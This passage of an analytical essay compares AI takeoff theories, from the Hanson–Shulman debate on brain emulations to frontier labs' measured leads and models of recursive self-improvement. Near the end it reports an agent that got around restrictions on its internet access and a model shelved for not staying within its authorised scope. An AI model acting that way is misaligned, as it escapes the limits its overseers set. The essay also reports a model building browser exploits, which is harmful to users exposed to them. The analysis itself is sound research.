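Better ems do more research, which makes the ems better still. Suppose a project has already spent 10,000 researcher-years, and *e* doubles whenever *s* doubles. If its hardware can run 1,000 ems, they will add about 10% to its knowledge in a year and double it roughly every seven years. With a hundred times as much hardware, the project's knowledge will double every 25 days.

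In this equation, extra hardware changes only the speed. A project with ten times as much hardware goes through the same stages in a tenth of the time, and if the efficiency gains run out, as Hanson expected the easy ones to, they run out sooner. The extra speed could still be enough to put a leader far ahead. If the efficiency of its ems doubled every 25 days, they would be a thousand times as efficient in a little over eight months, before a rival a year behind had started. If leaks had cut the lead to one month, the leader's ems would be only 2.3 times as efficient as the rival's, so much depends on leaks in Shulman's model, as Hanson also thought.

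The model also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. But Sandberg argues in his post summarizing the 2010 paper that ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Ems could avoid part of this problem by thinking faster, especially if most of their experiments also ran on computers.

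A government could provide the hardware by handing over much of its country's computing capacity, which Shulman thought would run millions of copies at once. He thought it absurd that a government would leave a private firm alone if it knew what the firm had. A firm that kept its ems secret might sell the music, books and games they made without revealing their origin, or make secret deals with a few billionaires.

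Shulman also thought that copies of a carefully chosen person would share that person's aims and so work together on a huge scale. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideological movements split. He thought a company seeking profit would mostly scan people who stayed sane as ems and could earn high wages, and he saw no reason to expect unusual loyalty from them. If he was right, the researchers themselves could leak information.

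### Opportunity cost and capital markets

Hanson called Shulman's growth argument a basic economic confusion. A firm that uses its own em for research bears an opportunity cost, the rent the em could have earned elsewhere. If an em costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $50, an hour of its research costs the owner $50, the same as anyone else would pay. Hanson argued that if buying from yourself at cost were a great advantage, firms would form large cooperatives to supply one another at cost. In practice, conglomerates usually do better when they break up.

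James Miller, an economist who wrote a guest post for the debate, objected that the rival could raise money as well. If investors expected it to make a profit in the long run, it could borrow whatever it needed, even if the leader was earning much more at the time.

Both objections are about money, but Shulman's leader also gains time. Hanson's point works well if the leader rents out its ems, because rivals can then use the same researchers. If the leader keeps them private, a rival has to hire human experts, and no amount of money will quickly produce 100,000 of those. Miller's own example assumes that the rival needs a lot of time to develop a cheap em. The leader would give up a lot of rent by hoarding its ems, but Shulman thought this could be worth it because selling them would expose the design to copying and end the monopoly.

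Miller's guest post describes a different start to the race. A group with $300 million rents off-peak computing power, enough to use about $3 billion of hardware for a thousand hours. If its em thinks at a tenth of human speed, the group gets a hundred hours of thought, or two and a half working weeks. That would be commercially useless, but it would prove that cheap ems were coming. Miller expected governments to then spend trillions on ems, and he worried about a race between the American and Chinese militaries. In that version of the computing-last case, the field could narrow to two very large rivals before anyone had a commercially useful em.

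### What this route implied for the 2020s

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected brain emulations within about a century and assumed they would arrive before other kinds of AI reached human level. He had regularly asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries.

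The book is about life after ems arrive, so we have to infer what it implied for the 2020s. If we combine it with Sandberg's dates, the decade should have had some scanning projects and models of small animals' brains, but almost certainly no human em. Other AI would have been useful tools, still far from human ability in most fields. No frontier labs would have been selling general-purpose models close to human level, so there would have been no race among them to measure. In emulation, we would expect scattered small projects, since the dozens of well-funded groups come only after the price of a serious attempt has fallen far enough.

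### Emulation today

That is a fair description of emulation, though not of AI. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) summarises that year's *State of Brain Emulation* report, whose research Schons led. He counts complete wiring diagrams for eleven animals, nine worms with about 300 neurons each and two fruit flies. No model of any brain is fully accurate yet.

Schons estimates that mapping a mouse's brain now costs more than $1,000 per neuron. His later essay about human-scale models, *Building Brains on a Computer*, argues that recent advances make it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or roughly $1.40 for each of its 70 million neurons. The savings would come from a gel that makes tissue swell, coloured labels that tell neurons apart and software that checks the tracing. Nobody has yet used these methods on a whole mouse brain, and a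 human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons.

Cell models are in a worse state, because researchers need recordings of living neurons to set the models' parameters. The best single-cell recordings cover about 80% of the neurons in a young zebrafish and half of those in a worm, but only 2% in a mouse and practically none in a human. In 2024, a group at Berkeley used a fruit fly's full wiring diagram to reproduce some of the brain activity involved in feeding and grooming. The group switched off most of the model brain to do this, and the model could not learn.

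Computing power is further along. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have run a simple model with as many neurons as a human brain on about 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of natural speed. It was not an em of any particular person. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a scan much too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron far fewer connections than a real one has. The main delay came from moving data between chips.

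So if an em arrives in the next few decades, computing power may well not be the last technology to be ready, although it was in most of Sandberg's histories. The AI industry has made this more likely by building data centres with many more chips than the Fudan group used. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, the makers of the first em might then have enough hardware to run many copies, which would make a sudden lead easier.

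The race Hanson expected has not begun. Schons estimates that only a few hundred people in the world work on brain emulation. He roughly estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s, though the human date may be 20 to 50 years too early. Hanson expected dozens of billion-dollar groups only when a billion dollars would buy a real chance of success, so their absence now is not evidence against him.

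### The route and the lead

Hanson underestimated how fast other AI would progress. At the rate he expected, twenty years of progress would have covered another 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability. Nine years after his book, Schons wrote that language models had surpassed people in many cognitive tasks. Language models may still stall and be overtaken by ems, but the forecast that ems would come first looks much less likely now than it did in 2016.

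His forecast of a small lead could still be right, because his reasons for it could also apply to language models. He expected few workable approaches, a rush of investment after the first success, and leaks. His figure of one year is harder to apply because it measures the wait after the first sane em, a single event that everyone would recognise. Language models have improved through a long series of releases with no such event.

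Shulman's argument doesn't depend on brains either. In his equation, *e* could be the number of AI programs doing research instead of the number of ems, and a lab could copy those programs too. But an em would begin with all the abilities of the researcher it was copied from, while a language model may write code well long before it can choose a good experiment. A lab might then have thousands of copies at work and still have to wait for its human researchers to choose the experiments.

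## How far apart the leading labs have been since 2020

Measuring one lab's lead over another requires a scale that covers models from different years and companies. The best available is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). The index covers only models released since the start of 2023, so we need other evidence for 2020 to 2022.

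### How the index works

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models all score close to zero on it and later ones all get nearly full marks. The index therefore combines many of them. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*. Each benchmark also has a steepness, *s*, which is how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. The score we should expect is

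expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *s* is 0.2, a model 5 points above the benchmark should score 73%, one 20 points above it 98%, and one 25 points above it 99%. Two models 5 points apart therefore get very different scores on a benchmark near their level and almost the same score on one that is far too easy for both.

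*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes how a statistical model puts AI models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties on one scale. The index can rank two AI models that have never taken the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they did take. Its units are arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores exactly 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores exactly 150.

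### Who has held the record

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 record-holders from then until June 2026. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held the record longest, for 98 days, and the median time was about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times after GPT-4, but many of these models replaced one from the same company. Epoch AI's data from September 2026 also contain 17 records after GPT-4. In eight of them OpenAI beat its own model, and in the other nine the record moved from one company to another. The record changed companies twice more by November, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held it.

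| Company | Model that took the record | Date | Weeks until another company took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 50 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 12 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | 29 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 31 |
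| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 26 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 12 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | |

From the release of Claude 3 Opus to that of Claude Fable 5, OpenAI held the record about 80% of the time, Anthropic 15% and Google 5%. OpenAI's longest continuous hold in that period lasted seven months, but it was split among four models, so it doesn't show up in the median of seven weeks per model.

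A dashboard by Globaia that uses Epoch's data counts twelve changes in which company held the record, one more than the table. A difference of one is not surprising, because Epoch treats any increase as a new record and recalculates old scores as it adds data. When it counted the record-holders, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 had 161.00, so OpenAI was still ahead. In the September data they had 161.71 and 162.48, which put Anthropic ahead. Whether Anthropic took the record in June 2026 depends on a gap of less than one point, and the margin of error on each score is about three points either way.

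### From points to months

If we know how fast the record rises, we can convert a gap in points into a time lead:

months = 12 × gap ÷ points gained a year

The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. A six-point gap therefore represents about five months of progress at the newer rate, down from a year at the older one.

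Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 164. Astra's two-point lead converts to 1.7 months. The next table applies the same conversion to each company's best model in mid-August, just before those two came out.

| Company | Best model | Score | Months behind |
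|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17.1 |

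Two companies were practically level at the top, and six more were four to six months behind, within about two points of each other. Google was in the second group, although it had held the record eight months earlier. Many other companies and research groups are too far behind to appear in the table. A list of "leading labs" includes only companies that have kept up, so the labs on it will always look fairly close.

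The gap at the top then grew. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November, compared with 169 for Astra, whose score Epoch had revised upwards. The five-point gap is equivalent to a little over four months. Epoch's trend line was at about 168 for that week, and Fable 5.2's score was at the top of its 90% range. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names it and Fable 5.2 as the two highest-scoring models on the index.

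Converting points to months gives only a rough guide to how long a lead will last. When o1 came out in December 2024, it was 7.5 points ahead of any other company's model, which converts to more than six months, but Google passed it in a little over three. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had a lead equivalent to five months and kept it for less than seven weeks. GPT-5.4 Pro's lead lasted three months, as expected from the conversion. If a follower is already training its next model, it is less far behind than its current model suggests.

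### Open-weight and Chinese models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch analysis, from October 2025, found a lag of three months.

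They also give an average gap of eight points. At 14 points a year, that would be almost seven months, not four. Part of the difference probably comes from jumps between releases. The closed model that first reached a given score usually went well past it, so counting from its release date makes the lag look shorter.

A lag of this length matters in practice. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build a working attack on each of six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000. Previously, this took a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model with advanced hacking skills.

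Every record-setting model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, came out a little over four months after an OpenAI model first passed its score.

The maximum lag is less certain. On the September 2026 scores, the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released 18 months after GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 came out 14 months after GPT-4 and scored only 1.6 points below it, so a small change in either model's score could reduce the lag to 14 months.

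### How long rivals took to catch up

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The Israeli company AI21 released a model of about the same size, Jurassic-1, in August 2021, about 14 months later. In December 2021, DeepMind announced Gopher, which did better than GPT-3 on most of the tests it was given. DeepMind had finished training Gopher a year earlier, so it had the model about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, though it didn't announce it until a year and a half after the paper.

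For later models we can use the index. The next table lists how many months each company took to release a model that scored at least as high as GPT-4, o1 or GPT-5.

| Company | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| xAI | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| Meta | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Alibaba | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 9 | 12 |

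The fastest rival needed a year to match GPT-4 but only about three months to match each of the other two. To match GPT-4, OpenAI's competitors had to build up the staff and computing power for much larger training runs, and several of them had both by the end of 2024.

Counting in whole months exaggerates some of the differences. In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 149.97, 0.03 points less than GPT-5. If that counts as a match, Anthropic caught up in less than four months instead of six.

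Reasoning models are the clearest example of a large advance that spread quickly. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024 together with a preview of o1, scored 6.6 points above the previous record. That was more than a year's progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-mini four months later, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so after a little over five. A jump that several competitors matched within months looks more like a large discovery that was copied fast than like a steady stream of small ones. But matching a score doesn't prove copying, because Google and others were already working on reasoning themselves.

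### What one number leaves out

*General capability*, an essay on what the vertical axis of such charts means, compares the index to IQ. The step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the size of each step depends on the statistical model. This is a problem for any estimate that converts a gap in points into years by dividing it by the points gained per year. Catch-up times are less affected because they depend only on which AI models scored higher and when they came out.

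Neither method is reliable if benchmarks cannot distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the index remains useful after some benchmarks reach their limit, but this works only if there are enough harder ones. If nearly all the tests were too easy, the leaders would seem close even if one was much better.

In 2026 Epoch changed its calculations to better estimate this uncertainty, using a method that can compare two models directly (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method gives a 99% chance that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 and a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model from the same month. OpenAI was therefore almost certainly ahead when it released Astra, but Anthropic may have caught up within weeks.

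An overall score also hides who leads at what. On Epoch's separate scale for mathematics, Astra set a record of 170. On the one for software engineering it scored 164, three points less than Fable 5.1. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compared three companies' models on several tests:

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
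|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |

Anthropic's entry is Mythos 5.2 on the science test and Fable 5.2 on the others. On RoboDojo, a simulation in which a model controls a two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic more than doubled its score on this test in about two months. A lead on one skill can be much larger than the lead on an average of more than fifty benchmarks.

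The index is also a poor guide to whether any of these models could do someone's job. Hong gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index may not show whether two labs are equally close to automating such work or one is much closer.

### Models the public cannot see

The index mostly compares models that companies have released. If the leader keeps a new model private for *p* months before releasing it and the follower does so for *q* months, then

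real time lead = public time lead + *p* − *q*

If two labs wait equally long between finishing a model and releasing it, the gap between their release dates accurately measures the leader's lead. But if the leader releases its model two months before the follower after waiting one month, and the follower waits four, the follower finished its model a month earlier than the leader.

Labs can take months to release a model after training it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch lists this version without a score. At the time, OpenAI had the record with GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 3.6 points ahead of Anthropic's best scored model. If the early Mythos was already as good as Fable 5, which Anthropic released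 in June, Anthropic was about four points ahead of OpenAI.

The index can sometimes reflect the ability of a model with restricted access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. Public tests of Fable should therefore give a fair idea of Mythos's general ability, though probably not of its abilities in hacking or biology.

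The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that a METR report about research at Anthropic concerned an internal model from a later generation than Mythos 5.2, though reasonably close to it in ability. METR also tested an early version of the Mythos 5.2 generation and found it better at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

OpenAI had an unreleased model as well. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic's five-point lead in November was therefore over OpenAI's best released model, which may not have been the best it had built. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the successor that OpenAI did release.

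Safety pauses also affected the race. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. At the recent rate, a lab that makes no progress for a month while its rival continues loses a little over one point. The pauses are too short to explain a four- or five-point gap on their own, but they could explain much of a two-point gap.

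### Computing power

Two labs with equally good models can differ greatly in how much they can use them. The index scores a model's answers but doesn't measure how many copies its owner can run. A lab with three times as many chips as its rival could run three times as many copies.

Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Companies rarely disclose their own computing power. The amount of new computing power installed worldwide doubles every nine months. If China's share stayed the same, it would reach the current US rate of installation in about two years. Chinese models have been only seven months behind on average, so their developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways, which could include better methods, copying and chips rented abroad.

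Epoch's rough estimates also suggest that using more training compute is not enough to produce the best model. Epoch estimates that xAI used nearly eight times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, scored about three points lower. DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly equalled GPT-5 with about a seventh of its training compute, though it came out more than eight months later. The compute needed to reach a given level evidently falls quickly, which helps followers. It also helps a leader with the most chips if that leader can use the same efficiency gains to train a better model.

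### Why the labs stay close

The labs all use the transformer architecture, which makes it easier for them to reuse other people's improvements, and they can learn about those improvements from published work. OpenAI tried to withhold the important details of o1. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. After that, even labs that had not worked out how to train a reasoning model could read about a method that worked.

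Published knowledge, money and chips were not enough to keep every lab close to the lead. In July 2024, the best models from Meta and the French company Mistral were within three points of the record. By April 2025, Meta was more than eleven points behind, despite having plenty of money and chips. Mistral, which had far less of both, was 19 points behind in April 2026.

Meta's recovery followed a change of staff. In the summer of 2025, it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some for extraordinary pay, and in April 2026 its new group's first model was six points behind the record. Meta's heavy spending on data centres may also have helped, but other companies with experienced staff have advanced quickly too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it took the record from OpenAI three years later. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer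 Mira Murati launched in February 2025, had a model level with GPT-5 by July 2026. Researchers who move bring knowledge that isn't in published papers, such as which promising ideas have already failed.

Suppliers and investors have reasons to support more than one lab. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers. Google designs its own chips and rents many of them to Anthropic, in which it also owns a stake. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. These links match several of the factors Hanson lists as affecting leads. A lab that falls behind can usually buy the same equipment as the leader, but the gap may still widen if a supplier with limited stock favours one customer.

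A lab can also train its model on a rival's answers, a form of distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek doing this. How much a follower gains depends on what it copies. Vicuna, an early attempt from 2023, was one of Meta's small LLaMA models trained further on people's conversations with ChatGPT. It scored 94 on the index, compared with 100 for the original LLaMA model, a difference well within the margin of error, so the extra training seems to have added little general ability. DeepSeek had much better results when it trained smaller models on R1's written reasoning.

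Distillation explains the short lag of open-weight and Chinese models better than it explains changes in which lab leads. A lab that learned only from a rival's answers would struggle to pass that rival, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another. Each must therefore have made advances of its own or put other people's ideas to better use.

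## What close rivalry among labs says about each theory

Of the four industry patterns, the one with a few close rivals best fits the labs' recent record. How much this should change our confidence in a theory of takeoff depends on how much more or less likely the pattern would be if that theory were true than if a different one were.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this comparison. It is the probability of an observation under one theory divided by its probability under another. To use it, start with the odds you gave the two theories before the observation and multiply:

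new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the ratio is 1, the observation should not change your mind at all, however surprising it is.

### How likely was a few close rivals?

None of the five theorists gave a probability for any of the four patterns. The figures below are a later reader's rough judgments, and another reader could reasonably differ by 0.1 or 0.2 on any of them. Each figure depends on a bridging assumption.

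| Theory | Probability of a few close rivals | Bridging assumption | Support in the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's local takeoff, small-group reading | 0.1 | The field stays cheap and scattered until one small team crosses the threshold | He described the small team explicitly, but not the rest of the field |
| Yudkowsky's local takeoff, threshold reading | 0.4 | Ordinary business conditions shape the industry until some project crosses the threshold | Fairly good: his 2013 report allows for a large agency, and he did not forecast market shares |
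| Bostrom's comparison of leads and takeoffs | 0.5 | AI companies are about as far apart as the governments in earlier technology races | Moderate: he estimated leads from those races but left the size of the winner open |
| Christiano's continuous takeoff | 0.7 | Each new system costs so much more than the last that only a few firms can compete | Good on competition, weak on the number of firms |
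| Hanson's small innovations | 0.4 | Training a general model costs too much for most firms | Good on short leads, but he expected many more firms |
| Drexler's AI services | 0.3 | A few firms own most of the services | Weak: he thought automated research could go with strong or weak centralisation |
| Hanson's forecast that ems come first | 0.05 | Other AI stays far from human ability until ems arrive | Good on slow progress in other AI, silent about its makers |

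The last figure is low because this forecast did not allow for a race between frontier labs in the 2020s. It is relevant only to the route to advanced AI, not to how long leads last.

Suppose someone began with even odds between distributed progress and local takeoff, and thought the probability of a few close rivals was 0.7 under distributed progress. If they thought it was 0.1 under the small-group reading of local takeoff, the likelihood ratio is 7, and seeing a few close rivals raises the probability of distributed progress from 50% to about 88%. If they instead used the threshold reading and thought it was 0.4, the ratio is only 1.75, and the probability of distributed progress rises to about 64%.

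Both calculations use the same evidence and differ only in what they take Yudkowsky's theory to have implied about the industry before takeoff. Someone unsure which reading is right could divide the 50% for local takeoff equally between them. Distributed progress then rises to 74%, while the small-group reading falls from 25% to 5% and the threshold reading from 25% to 21%. On these figures, close rivalry is strong evidence against an obscure team winning but weak evidence against a large lab winning.

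Byrnes would dispute the 0.1 figure. He expects takeoff to come from a different kind of AI, and if it does, close rivalry among the makers of language models is much weaker evidence against the small-group reading.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began 90% confident in local takeoff would end up giving distributed progress a 44% probability with a likelihood ratio of 7 in its favor, but only 16% with a ratio of 1.75.

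### Three companies are not a distributed industry

"A few close rivals" combines two observations, that the leads are short and that there are only a few leaders. The first supports Hanson's theory and the second counts against it. Suppose that, under his theory, short leads had a probability of 0.8 and, if leads were short, so few leaders had a probability of 0.5. The product is the 0.4 in the table. Under the threshold reading of local takeoff, the corresponding probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.8, which also give 0.4.

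On these numbers, short leads favour Hanson's theory over the threshold reading by 1.6 to 1, but the small number of leaders counts against it by the same factor, so the odds between the two don't change. Christiano's theory does better because, with the table's assumption about rising costs, it explains both observations.

The lack of one clear leader does not necessarily support distributed takeoff, because Hanson imagined a great many teams with much sharing between them. Only three labs have held the record since 2023. If two of them merged, or a government took control of one and closed another, the frontier would become much more concentrated within weeks. An industry with fifty comparable labs could lose several without much effect.

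The many firms that build products on the leading models broaden the industry, but most of them could not replace those models if the labs stopped selling access. Open-weight models are better evidence for Hanson's side, because they lag the best closed models by only about four months and their developers cannot withdraw them.

### Takeoff has not begun

A defender of local takeoff can correctly object that nobody has yet tested the theory's central claim, that takeoff will be local. Like UberTool Corp, a lab that will later outgrow the world could look unremarkable a year beforehand. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an essay about whether self-improvement leads to a single winner, adds that the early stages could be hard to notice because they might need few outside resources. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,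 likewise concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

But if local takeoff is compatible with anything that happens before the threshold, nothing that happens before it can support the theory. Yudkowsky's supporters cannot count GPT-3's breadth as evidence for local takeoff and then dismiss close rivalry among labs on the grounds that the threshold has not been reached.

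Your confidence in a theory now should equal the average of the confidences you might have later, weighted by how likely each is. It is therefore inconsistent to say that one clear leader would have raised your confidence in local takeoff but that its absence doesn't lower it. Suppose a supporter was 50% confident in local takeoff, expected one clear leader with probability 30%, and would have become 70% confident on seeing one. Without a clear leader, that person's confidence should fall to about 41%, since 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 41% is about 50%.

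The right probability is less obvious for a theory that does not mention the industry. A supporter of local takeoff can use ordinary economics to forecast the years before the threshold, as anyone else would, so the four patterns should not each get 0.25 just because there are four of them. If economics alone made a few close rivals 70% likely, their probability under the threshold reading would also be 70%, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the 64% in the example would go back to 50%.

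The table's 0.4 is a compromise. By 2019, it was reasonable to expect that training would be expensive and that there would therefore be few competitors. That was much less reasonable in 2008, when Yudkowsky himself thought a desktop computer might be enough. A reader who assesses his theory as it stood in 2008 should use a lower figure than one who keeps the threshold but drops his views on hardware. However, the second reader is assessing a revised theory, and its better fit with the evidence should not count in favor of the original.

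### Counting one cause three times

1a3orn's scoring gave Hanson separate points for the ease of sharing improvements and for the importance of computing power. Short leads might seem to be a third success. If the three were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 27, which would take someone from even odds to 96% confidence in distributed progress.

The labs' similar designs, similar budgets and short leads are not independent, because all three owe a lot to the transformer. Transformers keep improving when researchers train larger versions on more data, so most labs adopted them, and the serious competitors were companies that could raise billions of dollars for computing power. The similar designs and budgets then helped to keep the leads short.

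The right method is to ask how much each fact adds for someone who already knows the others. Suppose the shared architecture has a ratio of 3, and heavy computing and short leads each multiply it by only 1.2. The combined ratio is then 4.3 and the final confidence is 81%. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show how double counting can make moderate evidence look almost conclusive.

Short leads provide some further evidence, because a shared architecture did not guarantee them. Meta and Mistral used transformers and still fell a long way behind. Counting each change of record-holder as separate evidence would overstate the case, since most involve the same few companies, which share sources of chips, staff and published research.

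### Would automated research make the leads grow?

Changes in the labs' leads will be more informative evidence as AI does more of the research behind the next AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that this could allow "a temporary lead" to be "parlayed into a durable advantage". If he is right, leads should start to grow before anyone has a fully self-improving AI.

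*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that self-improvement produces a single winner only if it is the fastest way to progress. A lab that uses its own AI to improve quickly will not pull ahead of rivals that can improve as quickly by copying it.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI self-improvement with several labs at once. In his model, an improvement in a lab's AI makes later research more productive but also uses up some of the easier discoveries. He divides the first effect by the second to get a reproduction number, which plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*. A small improvement leads to larger ones later if this number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1. Each lab also gains from the others' improvements.

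The simplest case has two equal labs and no delays. Let *w* be the feedback within each lab and *t* the feedback each receives from the other. If one lab is ahead of its expected path by a small amount *x* and the other by *y*, Burtsev's equations make these amounts change at rates proportional to

(*w* − 1)*x* + *ty* and (*w* − 1)*y* + *tx*

Adding the two gives (*w* + *t* − 1)(*x* + *y*), so the labs' joint progress compounds if *w* + *t* is more than 1. Subtracting them gives (*w* − *t* − 1)(*x* − *y*), so the gap between the labs grows only if *w* − *t* is more than 1.

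| | Within each lab (*w*) | From the other lab (*t*) | Joint progress (*w* + *t*) | Gap (*w* − *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs that share a lot | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2, so it feeds on itself | 0.2, so it shrinks |
| Labs that share little | 1.15 | 0.05 | 1.2, so it feeds on itself | 1.1, so it grows |

The labs' combined progress speeds up equally in both cases, but the gap between them shrinks in one and grows in the other. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research therefore isn't enough to tell whether takeoff will be local. We also need to know how much of each improvement reaches other labs.

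The gap here is in capability, and it can grow while the time lead stays the same, as with the two accelerating cars in Kokotajlo's review. A growing time lead would be a stronger sign that one lab was pulling away, because it would mean the leader was also getting through each stage faster than its rival later did.

Burtsev simulated three labs that mostly kept their improvements to themselves. The leading lab started with a reproduction number of exactly 1 and the others started below 1, and the gaps between them gradually widened. He also simulated three labs that shared freely and could sustain an acceleration only together. Although he assumed that the sharing labs put in 20% less research effort, they took 2.8 years to go from AGI to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for the secretive labs. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanisms, so the dates are not forecasts. The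 simulations do show that a distributed takeoff could be faster than a local one, as Hanson's forecast of a fast but worldwide takeoff requires.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the feedback within a single AI research system. They multiply three quantities:

feedback = return to research × research gained from better AI × AI ability gained from better algorithms

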